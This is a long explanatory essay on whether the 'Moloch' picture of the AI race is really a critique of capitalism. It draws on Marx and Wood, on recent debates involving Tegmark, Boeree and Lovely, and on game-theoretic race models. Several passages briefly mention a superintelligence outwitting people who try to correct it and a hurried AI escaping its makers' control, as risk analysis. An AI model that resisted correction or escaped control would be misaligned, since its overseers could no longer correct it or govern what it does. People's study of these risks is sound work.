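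The steel owners were therefore not in the kind of multipolar trap the potters described. Night work suited them, and the boys it harmed had no part in the competition. Marx's account covers both kinds of owner, while Alexander's fits the potters much better than the steel owners.

### Why Marx did not blame competition itself

In notebooks written in 1857–58 and published long after his death as the *Grundrisse*, Marx explained what he thought drove the competition. Adam Smith had argued that the rate of profit falls as capital accumulates because more owners compete. David Ricardo replied that competition can level profits between trades but cannot lower the average. Marx agreed with Ricardo and generalized the point. He wrote that competition "executes the inner laws of capital" and makes them compulsory for each firm, "but it does not invent them".

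If two bishops compete to have the taller cathedral, each is under pressure to build higher. The rivalry explains why they keep building, but to explain why they build cathedrals rather than breed horses, we have to know what their society rewards. Marx thinks that people who blame competition for what firms do have likewise explained the pressure on firms but not why it pushes them toward a particular goal.

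Firms compete to turn money into more money. In his *Reviews of Capital*, Marx's collaborator Engels sets out the two formulae Marx used to explain this. A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread exchanges a commodity for money and the money for another commodity (C–M–C). A merchant who buys cloth to sell it again exchanges money for a commodity and the commodity for money (M–C–M). The weaver gains something to eat, but the merchant gains only if he ends up with more money than he started with. Marx therefore writes the merchant's formula as M–C–M', where M' is the larger sum.

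The sixth notebook of the *Grundrisse* takes an example from the Scottish clergyman Thomas Chalmers, in which a capitalist has £20,000 this year and wants £24,000 next year. Hunger for bread has a limit, but he has no reason to stop at £24,000, because sums of money differ only in size and a larger sum is always better.

*The Working Day* offers some historical evidence for this. Marx argues that when people produce mainly for use, their wants limit how much work a master demands. In the ancient world, he says, overwork became horrible only in the gold and silver mines, where the product was money itself. Slavery in the American South kept "something of a patriarchal character" while plantations produced mostly for local needs. Once cotton exports became vital, some planters calculated that it was profitable to work a slave to death in seven years.

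Marx is far too kind to slave-owners in his sketch of the early South, and he gives no figures for the change. The mines are more interesting because they suggest that the pursuit of money can be murderous without a modern competitive market, but they also show that this doesn't require capitalism.

Giulio Palermo (2017) gives a modern version of the whole argument in *Competition*, which argues that competition enforces capital's laws but does not cause exploitation. A worker can leave any employer but, having no land or tools, must then find another. That dependence lets employers as a class take some of what workers produce. Competition among employers determines how they divide the profit, though another arrangement could also divide it. On this view, a merger that ended all competition in an industry would leave its workers no better off.

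Palermo also objects to the kind of argument Alexander makes, though he does not mention Alexander. He says that economists treat competition as natural and everlasting, even as a law of biology, when in fact capitalism spread economic competition through society and people then began to see competition everywhere. Marx makes a similar complaint in the *Grundrisse*, where he accuses Malthus of treating overpopulation as the same thing in every age. Athens sent its surplus citizens abroad as colonists, whereas England put its surplus workers in workhouses, often when there was enough food, because they had no jobs and so could not buy it. Marx would surely have made the same objection to Alexander's argument, which moves from rats on an island to clothing firms.

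The warning is fair, since two traps with the same payoffs may need different remedies. But it doesn't refute Alexander. Rats starve regardless of what economists believe, and a pattern can exist in many settings even if people learned to notice it because of capitalism.

The claim that competition merely enforces the demands of capital has two weaknesses. The first is that Palermo himself says capital cannot exist without competition and calls them two sides of the same coin. If the two always occur together, it is hard to find a case that would show which of them causes the harm. The second is that money is not the only thing people can want endlessly. Rank and military strength have no natural limit either, because each is worth having only in comparison with what others have. A king with 20,000 soldiers may well want 24,000 next year, and will certainly want them if his neighbour has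 22,000.

### Marx's own Moloch

Marx used the name Moloch more narrowly than Alexander did. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, a manuscript of 1861–63, he applied it to capital that its owner lends at interest.

A manufacturer who borrows £100 has to buy materials, hire workers and sell what they make before there is any profit to share with the lender. The lender sees only that £100 went out and £105 came back. The formula M–C–M' becomes M–M', "money which creates more money", which leaves out the factory, and interest seems to come from money as pears come from a pear tree. Marx calls this a fetish, meaning that people credit a thing with a power that comes from relations between people.

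The illusion is most extreme with compound interest. Marx writes that capital earning it "appears as a Moloch demanding the whole world as a sacrifice", though its demands are never met. At 5% a year, £100 grows to about £3.9 trillion in 500 years. No economy could keep paying compound interest at that rate to everyone with money to lend.

So Marx's Moloch is the way capitalism looks when lending hides the work that pays the interest, rather than competition or capitalism itself. He adds that critics who attack interest but not production are attacking only a consequence. Industrial capitalists themselves, he says, attacked moneylenders in this way in the seventeenth century, because the moneylenders then had the upper hand over them.

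### What market dependence adds

M–C–M' cannot by itself explain what makes capitalism different, because it also describes the merchants of earlier centuries, who faced nothing like the constant pressure to produce more cheaply that Marx saw in Lancashire.

For Wood, the change was that English tenant farmers came to depend on the market. In *From Opportunity to Imperative*, she calls compulsion, rather than choice, the distinctive feature of the capitalist market. In *A Response to Critics*, she defines capitalism as compelling both classes. Workers must sell their labour to live, and owners must sell their products at a competitive price to remain owners.

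Landlords in the two countries also faced different pressures. A French lord could increase his income by taking more from peasants through rents, courts or taxes. English landlords had less power to do this but owned an unusually large share of the land, so their income depended more on how much their tenants produced. Once some tenants farmed more productively, they could ruin even farmers with secure leases and some who owned their land, because they all sold in the same markets.

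Wood's history also bears on Alexander's fourth brake, coordination. Peasant villages had long restricted how people used the land, to conserve it or to leave something for the poor, much as Törbel did with its cows. From the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, English landlords and capitalist farmers pressed to abolish these customs because they got in the way of profitable farming, and judges often accepted "improvement" as a reason to override them. If that is right, market dependence both put people into competition and gave the winners a motive to dismantle the arrangements that had limited it.

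Wood builds on the work of the American historian Robert Brenner, whose 1976 article on European farming set off a long dispute. Scholars later collected the exchange in *The Brenner Debate* (1985), as Wood (1996) records in *Capitalism, Merchants and Bourgeois Revolution*. Brenner observed that population rose and fell across most of Europe, and trade reached most of it, but the results differed. Lords in much of the east tightened serfdom, French peasants kept their plots, and in England competing tenants transformed agriculture. Brenner concluded that the relations between lords and peasants explained the difference, since population and trade could not.

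Market dependence, not rivalry, explains why English and French farming diverged. French lords were at least as quarrelsome as English ones, and France had plenty of merchants. If rivalry or greed were enough to force continual cost-cutting, French farming should have changed in the same way at the same time.

I wouldn't be too sure of this, though, and neither should a reader who finds the story neat.

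Wood herself lists other ways in which England was unusual, including a centralized state, good roads and a huge capital city. A comparison of a few countries cannot separate the effects of these from the effects of the leases. Rocksalted's *Ellen Meiksins Wood*, a blog review of her book on the origin of capitalism, calls the book a partisan summary of a debate that she presents as largely settled.

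The Danish philosopher Søren Mau develops the general theory in *Mute Compulsion* (2023). The title comes from a phrase in *Capital* about the economic pressure that keeps workers at work without anyone having to threaten them. Mau argues that this form of power is distinct from both violence and persuasion because it works through control of the things people need to live. It has a vertical side, between those who own the means of production and those who don't, and a horizontal side, among competing firms and among competing workers. Owners benefit from the vertical side and are subject to the horizontal one, so Marxists don't have to choose between blaming capitalists and blaming the system.

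### The objection from armies

States, like firms, can be forced to keep innovating to survive. When cannon made medieval walls useless, European rulers had to rebuild their fortifications at ruinous expense, and then pay for bigger armies to besiege the new ones. A ruler who fell too far behind could lose their country. Few of these states were capitalist in Wood's sense, but the pressure on them was as external and coercive as the pressure on firms in Lancashire.

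The Marxist reply is that this pressure had a different effect. Wood says that landed aristocracies throughout history enriched themselves by improving their military, judicial and political powers, rather than by making the people who worked for them more productive. Brenner calls this "political accumulation". A lord threatened by a stronger neighbour needed more soldiers, and usually paid for them by taking more from the peasants. This rivalry produced better guns and more efficient tax collectors, but most farming changed little. Under market dependence, the makers of bread and cloth also face competitive pressure, in peacetime as much as in war.

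The reply defends Wood's history well, because it explains why centuries of war did not bring about steady growth in productivity. But accepting it means accepting that rivalry without market dependence can force relentless innovation in whatever decides the contest, and this matters a great deal for AI. An AI system can be both a product that a company has to sell and a weapon that a government is afraid to be without. Market dependence would explain why a company can't delay a profitable release, but it isn't needed to explain why a general staff that expects AI to decide the next war would refuse to wait. State-run arms races are a better guide to the military case than sixteenth-century leases are.

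## The dispute over whether Moloch is another name for capitalism

AI risk became a subject of wide public debate in 2023, the year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. People who worried about it then had to explain why companies were building something that some of their own leaders called dangerous. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce such dangers, gave the same answer as Alexander. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Moloch tricks people into the race, and that although they see the trick, "we still have no choice but to fall for it".

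In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, a blog post about the interview, the sociologist Mark Carrigan finds this answer very strange. Carrigan argues that Tegmark was talking about competition between capitalist firms, but explained it with a demon from folklore instead of political economy or even ordinary economics. He says Tegmark sometimes uses "Moloch" as just a synonym for capitalist competition, and at other times uses it to explain away the destructive motives of real people.

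Carrigan also suspects that Tegmark believes in Moloch as an actual force in society. That seems unfair, since the trick Tegmark describes is the fish farmers' problem under the name Moloch. But the main complaint doesn't depend on that suspicion. Saying that Moloch drives the race tells a listener that there is a trap, but not who owns the companies or what their investors expect. *Toward AI Realism*, an essay in the left-wing journal *Spectre*, starts from those facts instead. It argues that companies create large AI models to maximise profit, and that the models are a product of the social relations behind them.

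### Other positions since 2023

Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who trained in astrophysics, defends the name in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). She thinks it helps to have a villain with a name and a face, like the final monster in a video game. She calls Moloch the god of unhealthy competition and blames it for arms races, deforestation, clickbait and the race to artificial general intelligence. She says Google DeepMind was once alone in that last race, and that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined, the growing competition gave each company a reason to shift resources from safety to progress.

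Boeree thinks capitalism has created more prosperity than any other system but has the "fatal flaw" of reducing everything companies do to a single number, profit. Profit leaves out harms such as a polluted river or a population addicted to its phones, so companies that compete for profit ignore them. She wants companies to bear the cost of such damage.

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, the American journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) argued the case against capitalism. He was partly criticizing fellow socialists, who he thought had said almost nothing about the danger of extinction. He argued that companies pursuing profit impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and that the pressure to make a profit affects even those who don't care about money. One developer at a leading laboratory told him that its leaders expect AI to make money unnecessary,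 and seek profit mostly to raise funds. But the investors who provide those funds then press for profit.

Lovely ends his article by describing a conflict between trillion-dollar companies and civil society groups, and concludes that "it's capitalism versus humanity". Most of his evidence supports the weaker claim he makes in a heading midway through the article, that "Capitalism Makes It Worse".

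A reader on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, objected to Lovely's ending. The reader agreed that competition under capitalism helps drive the AI race but denied that this is unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalists, and in China the state sets many of the priorities for AI. Lovely replied that he had been describing the world as it is now, and that the philosopher David Chalmers had raised the same point with him. But he expects a government to be more willing than a firm to pay for safety. A firm can greatly increase its profits by replacing workers with AI. A government may gain economic growth and military strength, but it also has to worry about unrest and its own popularity.

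Another reader gave a second reason, which they saw mostly as a point in capitalism's favour. AI progress depends on buying huge numbers of computer chips, and under capitalism whoever buys them can keep the returns. Central planners could in theory spend 20% of national income on computers, but they would gain little from it personally. The first reader then accepted that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but denied that the effect is large enough to make the economic system the main issue. None of them had tried to measure the effect.

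Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks about global catastrophes, went further than any of them in a conversation with Boeree in March 2023. He argued that the global economy is already a misaligned superintelligence. It uses human minds to turn labour, ideas and natural resources into capital, much as the machine in the thought experiment turns everything into paper clips. Nobody directs it, but people's responses to profits and losses keep it going. In his view, AI speeds this process up because it can improve almost every other technology, including the ones that already do damage, so the danger can arise before artificial general intelligence exists.

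### How much choice the competitors have

Blaming a system can sound like an excuse for the people who run it. *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody, presents the most extreme version of the "no choice" view. It argues that if one company refuses to remove a safety limit, another will remove it, and the most reckless companies will outperform the most responsible. It expects governments to remove limits too, for military advantage. It concludes that humanity will be unable to stop, "not because of bad actors" but because of structural forces. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes a milder view. Lovely quotes him as saying that he doesn't think intentions matter much under such intense competitive pressure.

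Competitors are compelled to go along with the others if refusing would ruin them, but only pressured if they could refuse and survive the loss. The fish farmers are only pressured to switch off their filters until about 700 are off, and compelled after that. "Everybody else is doing it" is therefore a much better excuse for the farmers who switch off late than for those who switch off early.

Boeree draws the same distinction. She thinks a government with ten nuclear weapons that faces a rival with a hundred has no real choice. She contrasts this with influencers who use filters to make their faces look prettier and attract more followers. Boeree publicly opposed the filters and gained followers. So she thinks traps differ in intensity, and she wants the people caught in them to feel some guilt and responsibility, though not so much that they freeze.

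The founders of AI companies began with a great deal of choice, unlike Wood's English tenants, who had to compete for their leases because they had no other way to live. According to Lovely, the three leading laboratories all began as independent organisations with a mission, before either selling themselves to a technology giant or taking billions of dollars from one. They may now be under heavy pressure from their investors, but they chose to accept the investment.

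Lovely also points out that many people believe AI could wipe out humanity, but only the most ambitious and risk-tolerant of them started companies. He connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which one person acting alone can harm a whole group. Suppose 20 people could each start a dangerous project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe enough. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This can happen without any competition, but that first project can start a race that the cautious majority may then feel they have to join.

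A second excuse is that refusing would make no difference because somebody else would do the work. Boeree's example is a cattle farmer at the edge of the Amazon rainforest who expects a neighbour to clear the land anyway. With thousands of farmers, that is nearly right. The excuse is less convincing for one of a handful of leading AI laboratories, since its withdrawal would leave the others with one less rival to fear. But it still has some merit, because the staff of a laboratory that stopped might continue the work elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to all the company's employees, and most of them threatened to accept unless he returned.

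A good way to tell whether competitors are trapped is to look at how they treat rules that would also bind their rivals. The Staffordshire potters asked for such a law. Lovely compares AI with oil. ExxonMobil had established by 1977 that its product was warming the planet, and then lied to the public about it. Competition with other oil companies could explain why Exxon kept drilling. But the lie made it harder to pass a law binding them all, which a company trying to escape a trap would have wanted. By this standard, Altman's record in 2023 was mixed. He asked the US Congress for regulation in May, but he also lobbied over the European Union's AI law and briefly threatened to leave the region if the rules were too strict. In November he said current models didn't need heavy regulation. A company can have honest objections to a badly written rule, so one such episode doesn't prove much.

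Tegmark's account leaves more room for choice than his remark about Moloch suggests. He also called the contest a suicide race rather than an arms race, and a commenter on Madhav's *Summary* of the interview recommends that line as an answer to people who say America must push ahead of China. A company that was sure the winner would die along with everybody else would have no reason to race. Companies that race must therefore doubt the danger, or think the prize is worth the gamble, or think they are more careful than whoever would replace them. Evidence and argument could change all of these beliefs, whereas competitors in an ordinary multipolar trap can understand the situation perfectly and still be stuck.

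Critics of capitalism have the same problem assigning blame, since Marx also said that competition forces individual employers to act as they do. Lovely's article quotes Hendrycks on how little intentions matter, and later quotes the AI developer Connor Leahy, who blames unaccountable technologists in San Francisco who, he says, will risk everyone's life for a chance to live forever. In his 2026 book *Obsolete*, Lovely leans towards Leahy's view. According to Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely says that "a tiny group of people" with enormous resources is trying to make the rest of humanity obsolete.

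Hendrycks and Leahy can both be right, because they are answering different questions. Competition may explain why someone else would run a reckless laboratory if its present head resigned. It doesn't excuse the person who took the job or explain every decision that person makes. Even A. Nobody concedes in the essay that a small group of very rich and powerful people might slow the race if they recognised the danger, but expects someone else to keep pushing forward.

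### Who gains and who is harmed

In a pure multipolar trap all the competitors lose, so all of them would vote for a rule that ended it. If each farm's waste cost every farm only 20 cents a month instead of $1, each owner would earn $800 with no filters, more than the $700 they would each earn if everyone filtered. The owners would no longer be in a trap, and they would vote against a law requiring filters. The lake would be just as dirty, but if people in a town on the shore drank the water, only they would want it cleaned up.

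Many of the harms that critics of capitalism expect from AI resemble the second lake. Lovely reports that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, gained nearly $1 trillion in value in the year after ChatGPT appeared. His later Jacobin article, *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), describes AI as the latest tool for disciplining workers. It cites payroll data in which Stanford economists found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16% in just over a year. The fall may also have other causes. But if AI is responsible, the young people who couldn't find jobs are like the town, and Microsoft's shareholders are like the contented owners.

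*Extinction-level capitalism*, a June 2026 essay by Matthew Butterick, makes the fullest argument of this kind. Butterick is a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, so he is not neutral. He uses an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at a Californian university developed a tomato harvester that only growers with plenty of capital could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. The machine harmed the other growers and the workers because it worked extremely well, not because it was defective or misused.

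Butterick expects the same from AI on a much larger scale. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI companies will make goods cheap and give people a comfortable living. But workers won political power partly because industry needed their labour, and people who live on what an AI company gives them would have nothing to withhold. They would also have fewer rights. In the United States, the First Amendment protects people who criticise the government from losing unemployment benefit, but a private company could cut off its critics.

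Competition still matters in Butterick's account, because employers want to cut staff and spend on AI before their competitors do. He also notes that mass unemployment would reduce consumer spending, so employers as a group could have fewer customers. If the loss of customers outweighed the savings on wages, the employers would be in a trap after all. But the workers would suffer first and most, and an agreement among employers would not necessarily protect them.

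Extinction fits the trap best, because shareholders would die along with everybody else. Even so, people who face the same danger can stand to gain very different amounts. Suppose that everyone faces a 10% chance of being killed by AI. If things go well, the owner of a laboratory might become one of the richest people in history, while an office worker might lose a job, so only the owner has a reason to accept the risk. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". A few people wouldn't count human extinction as a loss at all. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told Lovely in an interview that biological extinction isn't the point, because understanding and intelligence could go on without humans.

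Boeree and Tegmark can accept all this without giving up the idea of a trap. The laboratories may be trapped in competition with one another while also harming people outside it. But Boeree and Tegmark can't assume that everybody wants the same rule. Shareholders might want the race to stop just short of extinction, and workers much earlier.

### Whether the picture replaces the critique of capitalism

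Carrigan worries that people talk about Moloch to avoid talking about capitalism. One way to check this is to look at the remedies these people propose. Boeree's examples of how people have escaped traps include three that did not change who owns anything: the Montreal Protocol against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the reduction of the world's nuclear weapons from about 60,000 to about 13,000, and the 1959 treaty that reserves Antarctica for peaceful science. She also has hopes for zero-knowledge proofs, which would not change ownership either. They are a mathematical technique that lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else, and they might let countries verify disarmament without giving away secrets.

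The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a government can stop one harmful product without abolishing the firms that make it. But the chemical industry could sell substitutes, which made this a relatively easy case. A company that has raised billions of dollars on the promise of replacing human labour has nothing comparable to sell if a treaty forbids this, so its owners will fight harder. Critics of capitalism help here by asking in advance who will oppose an agreement and what it would take to overcome that opposition.

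Boeree's list also supports the broader view, because two of her three successes restrained states rather than firms, and a theory only about profit would explain little about either. The broader view may also be more practical to campaign on, even for someone who thinks capitalism is the root of the problem, because few people expect to replace capitalism before advanced AI arrives.

Lovely seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Although his 2024 article sets capitalism against humanity, it discusses regulation, slowing AI down and cooperation with China, and doesn't call for an end to private ownership. People who blame Moloch propose much the same measures.

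Schmachtenberger's comparison goes beyond remedies, because it treats the economy and a dangerous AI as two examples of one problem. The AI Objectives Institute, a research group mentioned in Lovely's article, also studies both as misaligned optimisers. The comparison is useful because a system that rewards a single measure will tend to sacrifice whatever the measure omits, whether it consists of software or of companies. But it is also misleading, because a superintelligence could outwit people who tried to correct it, whereas an economy is made up of people, who have repeatedly passed laws, including the Factory Acts, against what it was doing. Firms also still need workers and customers, which protects both groups to some extent.

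That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that a maximally efficient market economy would eventually have no humans in it, because "humans are just very inefficient creatures for making money". Markus Anderljung of the think tank GovAI told him that anyone worried about capitalism now should worry even more about an economy run largely by AI systems trained to maximise profit. Both work on AI risk, so people on that side of the dispute already accept part of the critique of capitalism. Lovely shares some of their concern about AI. He writes in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that he isn't reassured when his left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence.

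### What each side would have to grant

Critics of capitalism would have to grant that ending private ownership may not end the race. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called it really weird that AI development isn't a government project. If the United States nationalised its laboratories, they would no longer have to satisfy shareholders, but they would still compete with China, and military leaders could be as impatient as investors. Even a single world government would employ researchers who compete for funds and prestige. Lovely replied on the forum that governments have more reasons than firms to be careful. That may well be true, but more careful governments might still race, and the argument applies to some governments more than others.

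People worried about AI would have to grant that the market is already an example of the failure they fear. Someone who thinks it reckless to tell a powerful machine to maximise a single number has little reason to trust a powerful company with the same instruction. They would also have to stop treating the profit motive as neutral in the AI race, because it influences who enters, how much money they have and which safety measures look too expensive.

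By 2026 the two groups were at least addressing each other. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post to effective altruists, Lovely said he had written the book for both left-wing sceptics and people who already work on AI. On 29 September, the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Visualizing Moloch*, about a short film on the AI race, repeated Tegmark's old explanation. Two weeks later Lovely was the guest on the same podcast, in *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us*. Political alliances have also become unusual. Jacobin's review of *Obsolete* mentions that Elon Musk has sided with a large trade union against the investor Marc Andreessen and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

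Such alliances could break down over the details of a deal. Suppose the leading laboratories agreed to develop AI slowly and safely, and governments enforced the agreement by keeping new competitors out. People who blame Moloch would have good reason to welcome the deal, because it would end the race. Critics of capitalism would see a cartel that had secured its profits and could still, if more slowly, replace as many workers as it liked.

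## How competition could produce an AI catastrophe: models and arguments

Both sides in the dispute over Moloch assume that competition could turn AI into a catastrophe. Researchers have described two ways this could happen. In the first, developers race to build a very powerful system and skimp on safety to get there sooner. In the second, companies and governments gradually replace people with AI, because those that do outcompete those that don't, until people have no influence over their own future.

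Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of the race, while the argument about gradual replacement is still mostly verbal. Anyone who builds a model has to write down every assumption, so we can check whether the recklessness depends on anybody wanting a profit. We can't use the model to predict what AI companies will do.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later ones build on. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

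Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore overtakes if

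*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the leader can adopt a safety level of at most *D*/*e* without losing the race. If *D*/*e* is at least 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and both teams start with full precautions, the runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. That is worth about 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 if the leader wins, so it makes the cut. The leader then cuts its own precautions to get back in front, and the runner-up cuts again. This race to the bottom stops when the leader is at 0.4 and the runner-up at 0.2. Cutting further would let the runner-up win, but with only about a 20% chance of success, and letting the leader win is worth just as much to it (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Other levels of enmity lead to the following outcomes.

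| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

With an enmity of 0.5, this race is a multipolar trap because it leaves both teams worse off than if they had kept every precaution. The leader would still have won, and the outcome would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. At an enmity of 1, however, the runner-up gets nothing even if the leader wins safely, so it has no reason to sign a safety pact.

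### What the teams know, and how many there are

Leads differ from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, talent and resources matter more than cutting corners, and the risk is lower. For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everybody's |
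|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams are always safest when they know nothing. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether a small cut would make any difference. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case.

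Extra teams usually increase the risk of catastrophe, partly because the best two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. But extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With capability's importance (μ) set to 4 and enmity to 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

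These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure capability and safety on a common scale. Two other simplifications matter more for the argument. In the model, teams can't choose not to build the AI, so somebody always builds it. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't reward a rival for slowing down.

### Where profit could come in

The teams in this model could be companies, ministries or universities. The economic system would affect the risk mainly by changing the number of teams and the enmity between them. Private ownership may well raise enmity. Investors who have put billions of dollars into one company get little if another takes the market, whereas a public institute that loses to another in the same country still shares in the benefits.

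But hostility between states can raise enmity just as much. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and two co-authors about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought about AI in the same way might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of it, even without pressure from shareholders.

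The two sources of enmity may also reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and cite research that attributes claims of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations on the American side. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. If this is right, some companies are making states more hostile to each other for commercial reasons.

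Enmity can also fall without any change of owner. Suppose two companies compete for a market in which the winner takes everything, so enmity is 1. If they sign a contract under which the winner pays the loser a third of its profits, the loser gets half as much as the winner keeps. Enmity then drops to 0.5, and with a lead of 0.2 the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms to study promises to share very large profits from AI. Such a promise leaves private ownership and the profit motive in place, and changes only how much the firms lose by coming second.

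### Profit with and without rivals

Comparing competing firms with the same firms acting as one is a good way to separate the effects of rivalry from those of seeking profit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competitors may release AI too early even when firms maximising their joint profit would release it at the best time for society. Competition can also delay release, because a firm may wait to learn from a rival's experience.

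Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the same comparison for three AI laboratories, each deciding how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The laboratories are equally selfish in both cases, but under the common rule none can gain by going faster than the others.

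Gan finds that laboratories rush because each wants to win the commercial prize and each bears only part of the danger it adds. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk. That share depends on which cause is removed first, and the average over both orders is 65%.

These numbers depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the pull of the prize so that the laboratories spend half their computing power on research, so any haste that nothing else explains counts as an effect of the prize. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average share due to the contest drops to 44%.

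In the model, laboratories would also slow down as much as they do under the common rule if they all published their findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear all of the danger that its research added. Critics of capitalism could fairly point out that this works by abolishing private property in the knowledge of how to build AI, though the companies themselves could stay private. Gan warns that real laboratories publish late and keep some research to themselves, and that their findings would also reach foreign rivals.

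In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that each new firm in the race shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. A public project that puts safety first can make private rivals more careful, but one that rushes would presumably just add another competitor.

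Rivalry causes most of the harm in these models, but a profit-seeking firm without rivals can be dangerous too. Bengio and colleagues treat harm to outsiders as a separate problem from competitive pressure, since a company has less reason to prevent damage that other people will suffer. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that even a monopolist keeps advancing until the extra profit no longer outweighs the added risk to its own business. The monopolist considers the possible loss of that business, which might be worth trillions of dollars, but ignores the loss of everybody's lives, which are worth far more. Merging all the laboratories into one would therefore end the race, but the merged company would still risk other people's lives for profit.

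### Do states want to win the race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, look at states instead of firms, and deny that states have to race. They are replying to people who want a crash programme, like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence in the United States before China does. They accept the proposal's assumptions that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival. But they argue that if both are true, a state should not want to race, even against a rival that isn't racing.

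A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent to an American AI project might attack first, perhaps by striking data centres. If the project survived, its makers would have hurriedly built a system strong enough to defeat any army, which would be deadly if it escaped their control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

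Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are not in a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each player does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does. They call the situation a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs like these, where a higher number is better for the state that is choosing:

| The state's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
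| Race | 2 | 1 |

Here, racing alone is worth only 2, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. Both states can get their best outcome without anyone to punish cheating, as long as they trust each other enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than 10, so each state would race even if it fully trusted the other.

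On these figures, states need little trust in each other to hold back. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its average payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above about 11%. That fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

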